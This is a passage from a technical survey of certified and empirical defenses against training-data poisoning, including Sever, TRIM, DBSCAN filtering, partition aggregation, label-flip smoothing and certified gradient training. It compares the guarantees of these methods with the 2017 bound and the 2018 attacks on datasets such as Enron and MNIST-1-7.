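The 2018 attacks succeeded on the datasets where Steinhardt and colleagues had obtained only weak certificates, and did much less damage where the certificates were strong.

| Dataset | 2017 certificate with oracle filters | Highest error from the 2018 attacks at ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | at most 7% error at ε = 0.3 | little change from 0.7% |
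| Dogfish | at most 10% error at ε = 0.3 | 8% |
| Enron | bound far above the loss from the 2017 attack | 23.7% |
| IMDB | bound far above the loss from the 2017 attack | 29.2% |

The figures in each row describe different defenses. The 2017 certificates assume true centroids and both filters at once, while the 2018 defender estimated the centroids and ran one filter at a time. The 2018 cutoffs were also looser. For Gaussian classes, removing 5% instead of the 30% illustrated in 2017 makes the slab almost twice as wide. The 2018 attacks therefore did not meet the assumptions of the oracle certificates, and an error above a certified value would not have disproved the certificate.

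This matters most for Dogfish. A certificate for ε = 0.03 would be lower than the one for ε = 0.3, and could be below the 8% that the influence attack reached. If so, the looser filters could explain the difference, as could the gap between training and test loss on a dataset with more features than images. The comparison is closer for MNIST-1-7, because Steinhardt and colleagues also analysed filters with estimated centroids on that dataset and found it safe up to ε = 0.05. The 2018 result agrees, but alone it would be weak evidence of safety, because the influence attack was the least effective of the three on Enron.

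On text, the 2018 attacks helped explain why the certified bounds were so much higher than the damage from the 2017 attacks. The 2018 poison raised the error on Enron by about 21 percentage points using only whole word counts, so much of the danger was real and did not depend on documents with fractional word counts, which nobody could submit. On IMDB, the error rose to 29.2%, from 23% under the 2017 attack, but the weaker filters may account for some of that increase.

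Koh and colleagues leave open whether decoy parameters could also help tighten the upper bounds and whether a certificate could cover the loss filter.

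## Later filters and certificates that do not depend on distance to a centroid

Each poison point in the 2018 attacks could pass the filters on its own, but together the points shifted the weights in the same direction. Some later filters test for this shared effect, or for other signs of poisoning that distance to a centroid misses. Most later certificates bound how much a few bad points can change the trained model or its predictions, without trying to identify those points.

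### Filtering by pull on the weights

*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2019) filters points by comparing their gradients instead of their positions. The gradient of a point's loss shows how strongly, and in which direction, the point pulls on the weights. Poison can move the trained weights far only if its gradients are large and point in similar directions, so Sever tests for both properties together.

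1. Train on all the points that remain.
2. Compute each point's gradient at the trained weights and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction v along which these centered gradients vary most. This is the top singular vector of the matrix that has one gradient per row.
4. Score each point by the square of its centered gradient's component along v.
5. Delete points with the highest scores and start again, until the variance along v is small enough.

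The earlier one-feature example shows what this adds to a loss filter, which kept three poison points at x = 40 because the trained model fitted them. But the gradients have to cancel at the minimum. Each of the 100 clean points has a gradient of −1, so the three poison points must supply +100 between them, or about 33 each. Sever would delete them first. (The poison sits exactly at the corner of the hinge loss, where the gradient can take any value from 0 to 40. Code that records 0 there would still single out the poison, because every other point in its class has a gradient of −1.)

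### What Sever guarantees

Low variance limits how far poison can shift an average, because a large shift also raises the variance. Suppose a small share w of the points shifts the average gradient by δ in some direction. Those points must lie about δ/w from the rest, which adds about δ²/w to the variance. If the poison can add no more than σ², then δ is at most about σ√w.

In the Gaussian example with 10,000 features, poison 100 units out shifted the mean by 2.9 at ε = 0.03, but it also raised the variance enormously. Poison that added only 1 to the variance would lie about 6 units out and shift the mean by 0.17.

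The version of Sever that Diakonikolas and colleagues analyse picks a random cutoff between zero and the highest score and deletes every point that scores above it, so a point's chance of deletion is proportional to its score. As long as the poisoned points account for most of the total score, each round deletes more poisoned points than clean ones on average.

The theorem lets the attacker replace a share ε of the clean points with anything, which makes this attacker stronger than the one in the 2017 game. It requires the clean gradients to have variance at most σ² in every direction, at every allowed weight vector, and their average to lie within σ√ε of the true average gradient. Then, with probability at least 9/10, Sever returns weights at which the slope of the true loss is at most a constant times σ√ε, plus any error in the training procedure. If the loss is convex, it is then close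 to its minimum.

The number of features does not appear in the error, because the condition concerns the variance in each single direction. In the Gaussian example, that variance is 1 however many features there are.

The guarantee explains why a filter of this kind can cope with many features, but unlike the 2017 bound, it doesn't give a defender a usable number for a particular dataset. For the hinge loss, the excess loss is of order ε^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors, and the method needs a sample of order d/ε. At ε = 0.03, ε^(1/4) is 0.42 before any constants, and d/ε is about 170,000 for Enron, which has 4,137 clean training emails.

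### Sever against the 2018 attacks

For their experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues replaced the random cutoff with a simpler rule that the theorem does not cover. It deletes a fixed share of each class in each of a fixed number of rounds. They set that share from the true poisoned fraction and raised it to allow for an attacker who puts all the poison in the smaller class. On Enron, where about 30% of the emails are spam, this means deleting about 5% of each class in each of two rounds at ε = 0.03, which removes roughly three times as many emails as the attacker added.

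The experiments on Enron used poison generated with the methods of Koh and colleagues under many different settings. At ε = 0.01, the worst attack on Sever raised test error from 3% without poison to 7.3%. The worst attacks on the other defenses, which included a distance filter and a loss filter, raised it to between 13.4% and 20.5%.

At ε = 0.03, Sever kept the error at or below 7% on 42 of 48 attacks. On the other six, the error was much higher, up to 13.5%. Some of the poison had a margin above 1 after the first round of training, so its gradient was zero and its score was low. Once Sever had deleted the rest of the poison, the retrained classifier misclassified these points and their scores rose, but two rounds were too few for Sever to delete them all. When Sever ran for three rounds and deleted a smaller share in each, the error was at most 7.4% on all six attacks.

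This is strong evidence that the 2018 poison leaves a detectable trace, since the same kind of attack reached 23.7% against the best of the five earlier filters. It is weaker evidence about an attacker who knows the defender uses Sever, because the researchers picked the most harmful of a set of existing attacks, none of which had been optimized to keep Sever's scores low. They also chose the third round after seeing which attacks succeeded. An attacker could try to exploit the same weakness on purpose, with several layers of poison that each become visible only after the previous layer is removed.

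One attack was tuned against Sever in a regression problem, predicting the activity of drug molecules, and the error stayed fairly small. But the attack had only two adjustable parameters, so the tuning covered a narrow range of attacks.

The Sever paper describes another limit. The method works best when clean gradients have no direction of very high variance, but real data often have a few such directions, and poison hidden along one would not stand out.

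### Trimming by training loss

Sever's first fit uses all the data, including the poison. TRIM, a regression defense published by Jagielski and colleagues in 2018, starts from a random subset instead. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020) describes TRIM's procedure.

1. Guess the poisoned fraction, and call the guess ε̂. From a training set of N points, pick N/(1 + ε̂) at random.
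2. Fit the model to those points.
3. Compute the loss of every training point, including those left out, and keep the N/(1 + ε̂) points with the lowest loss.
4. Refit and repeat until the selection stops changing.

The simple loss filter scores points once, using a model that the poisoned points may already have distorted. TRIM repeatedly refits the model and reselects points, so it can recover from a bad start by restoring points that a later model fits well. Neither step can raise the total loss on the selected points, so the procedure converges, but possibly to the wrong selection.

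The same steps can be applied to an SVM in the one-feature example, with 100 clean points, three poison points at 40 and a correct guess of 0.03 for the poison fraction. If the random start leaves out at least one poison point, the model fits the clean data, so the poison points have a high loss and TRIM discards all three. But 91% of random starts include all three poison points. The model then fits the poison, and TRIM never discards it.

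The defender can tell the two outcomes apart because the total loss on the selected points is zero in the first case and about 99 in the second. Fifty random starts would find the better outcome with about 99% probability. Restarts help less in a large dataset. With 124 poison emails on Enron, a random selection of the right size leaves out only about four of them.

TRIM also depends on ε̂, the guessed fraction of poisoned data. Müller and colleagues poisoned three datasets at ε = 0.04 and ran TRIM with guesses from 0 to 0.10. The error rose when the guess was too low, because poison stayed in the data, and when it was too high, because TRIM removed useful clean points. They object that the original evaluation gave TRIM the true fraction, which a real defender does not know. Their version, iTrim, searches for a good ε̂, and they report that it consistently did better than earlier defenses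 on 26 datasets.

The same researchers ruled out the sphere and slab filters before running any tests because Steinhardt and colleagues had shown that both fail on IMDB. This is a weak reason, since the same filters had a strong certificate on MNIST-1-7. A better reason is that both filters need class centroids, and a regression problem has no classes.

Müller and colleagues also found a case where limiting the influence of large errors was enough. They added 2% poison to medical records used to predict doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Their attack copies real records and moves the dose to the opposite extreme. The median error across seven models rose by about 30%, but the error of Huber regression, which gives large errors less weight, rose by only 1%. This poison has a high loss because it contradicts the clean data. Diakonikolas and colleagues found that coordinated poison often has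 a lower loss than the clean data, in which case a cap on high losses reduces the influence of clean points rather than poison.

### The difficulty of choosing what to keep

TRIM searches locally because the best selection is hard to find. Ding and colleagues proved a hardness result for a defender who knows how many outliers there are and wants to delete that many points to give the rest the widest possible margin. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a training set. Each true-or-false variable becomes a pair of points, and the defender can keep only one of each pair, so choosing which points to delete amounts to solving the puzzle.

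They also show that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can come arbitrarily close to the best margin in time polynomial in the number of points and the accuracy required. This leaves open whether a fast method could always get within, say, 10% of the best margin. The result also concerns the worst case, and ordinary emails or photographs may be much easier than translated logic puzzles.

The second half of the paper covers DBSCAN, a standard clustering method that can serve as a filter. The defender sets a radius and a minimum number of neighbours, and a point with enough neighbours within the radius is a core point. DBSCAN puts core points that lie within the radius of each other in the same cluster, then adds any other points within the radius of a core point. The defender runs it on each class and keeps only the largest cluster in each.

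Concentrated attacks defeat a nearest-neighbour filter because copies of a poison point form a dense group. DBSCAN puts those copies in their own cluster, which is smaller than the main one, so the defender deletes them all.

Ding and colleagues prove that the largest cluster is exactly the clean data if the clean points come from one connected region and cover it densely, and all the poison lies some distance outside it. The number of clean points needed depends on the region's doubling dimension, which measures how quickly the number of balls needed to cover the region grows as the balls shrink. Images of a rotating object may have thousands of pixels but vary in only a few ways, so their doubling dimension is low. Ding and colleagues conclude that high intrinsic dimension, more than a large number of features, makes it easier for an attacker to evade outlier removal.

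The method fails on the Gaussian example with 10,000 features, which has a high intrinsic dimension. Two clean points are typically about 141 apart, and a poison point 100 units from the centroid is also about 141 from a typical clean point. So any radius large enough to link the clean points also links the poison to them.

In tests on synthetic data, raising the intrinsic dimension reduced the accuracy of most defenses more than raising the number of features did. DBSCAN did considerably better than the sphere, slab, loss and nearest-neighbour filters against the 2018 min-max attack on three public datasets. None of the three was a text dataset like Enron or IMDB, and the attack was not designed to evade DBSCAN. An attacker might evade it by joining the poison to the clean cluster with a trail of points, a case the theorem does not cover. DBSCAN would also delete any rare subtype of a class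 that forms its own small cluster.

### Certifying a prediction by vote

Partition aggregation, a method by Levine and Feizi, limits the effect of poisoned points without having to identify them. It splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and combines their predictions by vote. A hash function assigns each point to a part based only on its content, so an added point does not change the other points' assignments and can change at most one vote.

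Suppose 1,000 models vote 621 to 379 for "spam". If 120 added points each flip one vote, the result is 501 to 499 and the prediction stands; a tie would take 121. This holds for any features and labels the attacker chooses, and the models may be neural networks. If the attacker alters existing points instead, each alteration can remove a point from one part and put a new one in another, so the same vote withstands 60 alterations.

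In *BagFlip*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2022) call the number of changes a prediction can withstand its certified radius. They point out that the guarantee also applies when the training set is already poisoned. If the set may contain 120 poison points, a vote of 621 to 379 shows the prediction would have been the same without them. A defender can therefore certify predictions from data of unknown quality, whereas the 2017 bound requires a clean sample.

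The weakness of partition aggregation is that each model receives little data. Even a unanimous vote withstands εn added points only if there are more than 2εn models, so each model trains on fewer than 1/(2ε) clean points, however large the dataset is. At ε = 0.03, each model trained on Enron would have to learn weights for 5,116 words from fewer than 17 clean emails. Partition aggregation suits large datasets and attackers who control a small number of points. It is of little use at the poisoned fractions in the 2017 and 2018 papers, unless the defender already has features that let a model learn from very few examples.

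Other methods train on random samples of the data instead of fixed parts. BagFlip, by Zhang and colleagues, trains each model on a random sample and randomly flips some of the sample's features and labels. It also flips some features of the test input, which lets it cover backdoor attacks as well.

### Changes to labels only

*Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (Rosenfeld, 2020) describes a certificate against an attacker who can change only labels. The defender imagines training many classifiers, each on a copy of the data with some labels flipped at random, and predicts by majority vote. Because the labels are already noisy, a few more flips by the attacker make little difference to the vote and can't overturn a large majority.

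Training thousands of classifiers for every prediction would take too much computation, so Rosenfeld uses fixed features and a linear classifier fitted by least squares. The classifier's score for a test point is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the weights do not depend on the labels. Since the random flips are independent, a standard inequality bounds the probability that the sum falls on the wrong side of the threshold, so the certificate requires no sampling.

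On the digits 1 and 7, an undefended neural network did worse than random guessing once the attacker had flipped 4% of the labels. At that level, 75% of the smoothed classifier's test predictions were correct and certified not to change. Adding more random label flips during smoothing extends the certificates to larger attacks but lowers accuracy when there is no attack.

Such a certificate guarantees that a prediction stays the same, but the prediction may still be wrong. Rosenfeld argues that this stability is what matters in loan or parole decisions, where a person wants to know that nobody tampered with the data to force the outcome. The 2017 bound cannot provide that assurance, because a classifier with a certified error of 7% might make its errors on exactly the inputs that the attacker cares about.

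Gupta and colleagues study targeted label attacks that involve no special learner. They count the fewest training labels that must change for some linear classifier to fit every label and give the chosen test point the attacker's label. To get a lower bound, they split the training data into small parts, solve each part exactly and add up the answers. The sum is valid because a classifier that solves the whole problem also solves every part. To get an upper bound, they add many copies of the test point with the attacker's label, train a classifier and count the original points it gets wrong.

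The two limits are usually far apart. On two classes from a set of clothing images with 10,800 training points, the average upper limit was 1,390 changes and the average lower limit was 0.01. On census data with 80,136 training points, the average upper limit was 2,542 and the average lower limit was 87, although the lower limit exceeded 500 for 5% of the test points. By contrast, changing two labels in a set of handwritten digits made a linear classifier misclassify a particular 0 as a 4.

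Neither limit is exact for a real learner. When the researchers changed the labels counted in the upper limit and retrained, the test point received the attacker's label in 17% of cases on the digits and in nearly all cases on several other datasets. The attacker may also need fewer changes than the lower limit, because an SVM tolerates some training errors and can adopt a classifier that does not fit every label.

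### Following the weights through training

The voting methods require a special learner. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, certify ordinary gradient training, including that of neural networks. For each weight they keep an interval that contains every value the weight could have reached under any permitted attack. At the start, both ends equal the initial weight. At each step they work out the lowest and highest gradients, g_L and g_U, that could occur, given the current intervals and the attacker's possible changes to the batch. With a step size of η, the ends then move as follows:

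θ_L ← θ_L − η g_U and θ_U ← θ_U − η g_L.

After training, the defender checks whether all weights inside the final intervals give the same prediction. If the attacker can add arbitrary points, training must clip each gradient, because otherwise a single point could move the weights any distance.

These intervals never shrink, because each step adds η(g_U − g_L) to the width, and that amount is never negative. If the attacker may replace three points in each batch of 100, and the learner clips each gradient component to between −1 and 1, the three points widen the range of the average gradient by at least 0.06. With a step size of 0.1, the interval then grows by at least 0.006 per step and 0.6 over 100 steps, which is more than the first weight in the two-dimensional example. Real training on a convex loss would pull a displaced weight back towards the minimum, but the interval rule does not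 account for that pull, because it combines the lower end with the gradient from the worst point in the interval.

Sosnin and colleagues accordingly find that useful certificates often require larger batches and fewer passes over the data than usual. The method also assumes the worst case for every weight at once, which no single attack can achieve. The attacker's allowance applies to each batch instead of the whole dataset. The exact 2026 method by Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues avoids this looseness, but only for small models.

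The intervals were tested on retinal scans by retraining the last layer of a trained network with a new disease category, in batches of 6,000 scans. When the attacker could change only labels, the certified accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy until the attacker could alter about 600 scans per batch. The certificates were weaker when the attacker could also change the images. On MNIST with flipped labels, the method beat randomized smoothing only for small numbers of flips, and it never beat partition aggregation. However, partition aggregation used 3,000 models in that comparison, while the interval method typically takes less than twice as long as training one model.

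### An attacker who reacts during training

All the certificates described so far assume that the attacker prepares the poison before training starts. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) consider a linear classifier that updates after every new point. Each new point is poison with probability ε, and the attacker chooses each poison point after seeing the current weights.

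The researchers bound the long-run average loss with a function V(θ) that works like a store of future damage. Suppose the defender finds a V and a number B such that, for every allowed θ and every permitted poison point,

ℓ(θ) + E[V(θ′)] − V(θ) ≤ B,

where ℓ(θ) is the hinge loss on clean data and θ′ is the weight vector after the next update. Adding this up over T rounds cancels every V term except the first and last. The average loss is therefore at most B plus a term that shrinks as 1/T. An attacker may accept a low loss now to set up a higher one later, but V charges for the preparation in advance. Bose and colleagues restrict V to quadratic functions, which turns the search for a low B into a convex problem.

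They assume that every input, clean or poisoned, has length at most 1. This limit replaces the feasible set in the 2017 bound, and the attacker may choose any point within it. With a penalty of strength λ and a suitable step size, the weights then always have length at most 1/λ, so the defender needs to check the inequality only inside a ball of that radius.

The tests covered pairs of classes from three image datasets, including the digits 1 and 7, with ε from 1% to 5%. The loss under three kinds of attack always stayed below the certificate. Like the 2017 bound, the certificate requires the defender to know the clean distribution, which in practice means having a clean sample. The certificate also applies only to an average over a long run, so the classifier could do much worse for a while.

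### How the guarantees compare with the 2017 bound

The methods address different problems, so a larger attack size in the last column does not mean a better defense. That column gives the proven limit where a method has one, and otherwise the attack size in the tests described above. "Clean data" refers to what the defender needs to apply the method; measuring accuracy also requires trustworthy test labels.

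| Method | What it limits | Changes allowed | Clean data needed? | Main assumptions | Size of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 bound, fixed filter | Average hinge loss | Added points that pass the filter | Yes | Convex loss; training loss close to test loss; filter keeps the important clean points | ε = 0.3 on MNIST-1-7, with at most 7% error |
| Sever | Average loss, up to unknown constants | Any replacement of a share ε | No | Clean gradients vary little in every direction; large sample | ε = 0.03 on Enron, tested only |
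| TRIM | Training loss on the points it keeps | Added points | No | Good guess of ε; search avoids bad selections | ε = 0.04 in the 2020 study, tested only |
| DBSCAN filter | Poison left after filtering (none) | Added points outside the clean region | No | Clean region connected and densely covered | Depends on density and intrinsic dimension |
| Partition aggregation | One prediction | Any added, removed or altered points | No | Repeatable training on each part | 120 added points for a vote of 621 to 379 |
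| Label-flip smoothing | One prediction | Changed labels | No | Features that the attacker cannot influence | 4% of labels on digits 1 and 7, with 75% certified accuracy |
| Certified gradient training | All trained weights, and so predictions and accuracy | A set number of altered, added or removed points per batch | No, if the allowed changes can be undone | Known starting weights and data order; clipping for arbitrary points | About 600 changed labels per batch of 6,000 scans |
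| Online certificate | Long-run average hinge loss | Each new point is poison with probability ε | Yes | Known clean distribution; inputs no longer than 1 | ε = 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Label-change estimate by Gupta and colleagues | Number of changes needed to alter one prediction | Changed labels | Yes | Final classifier is linear and fits every label | Varies by test point; lower limit often near zero |
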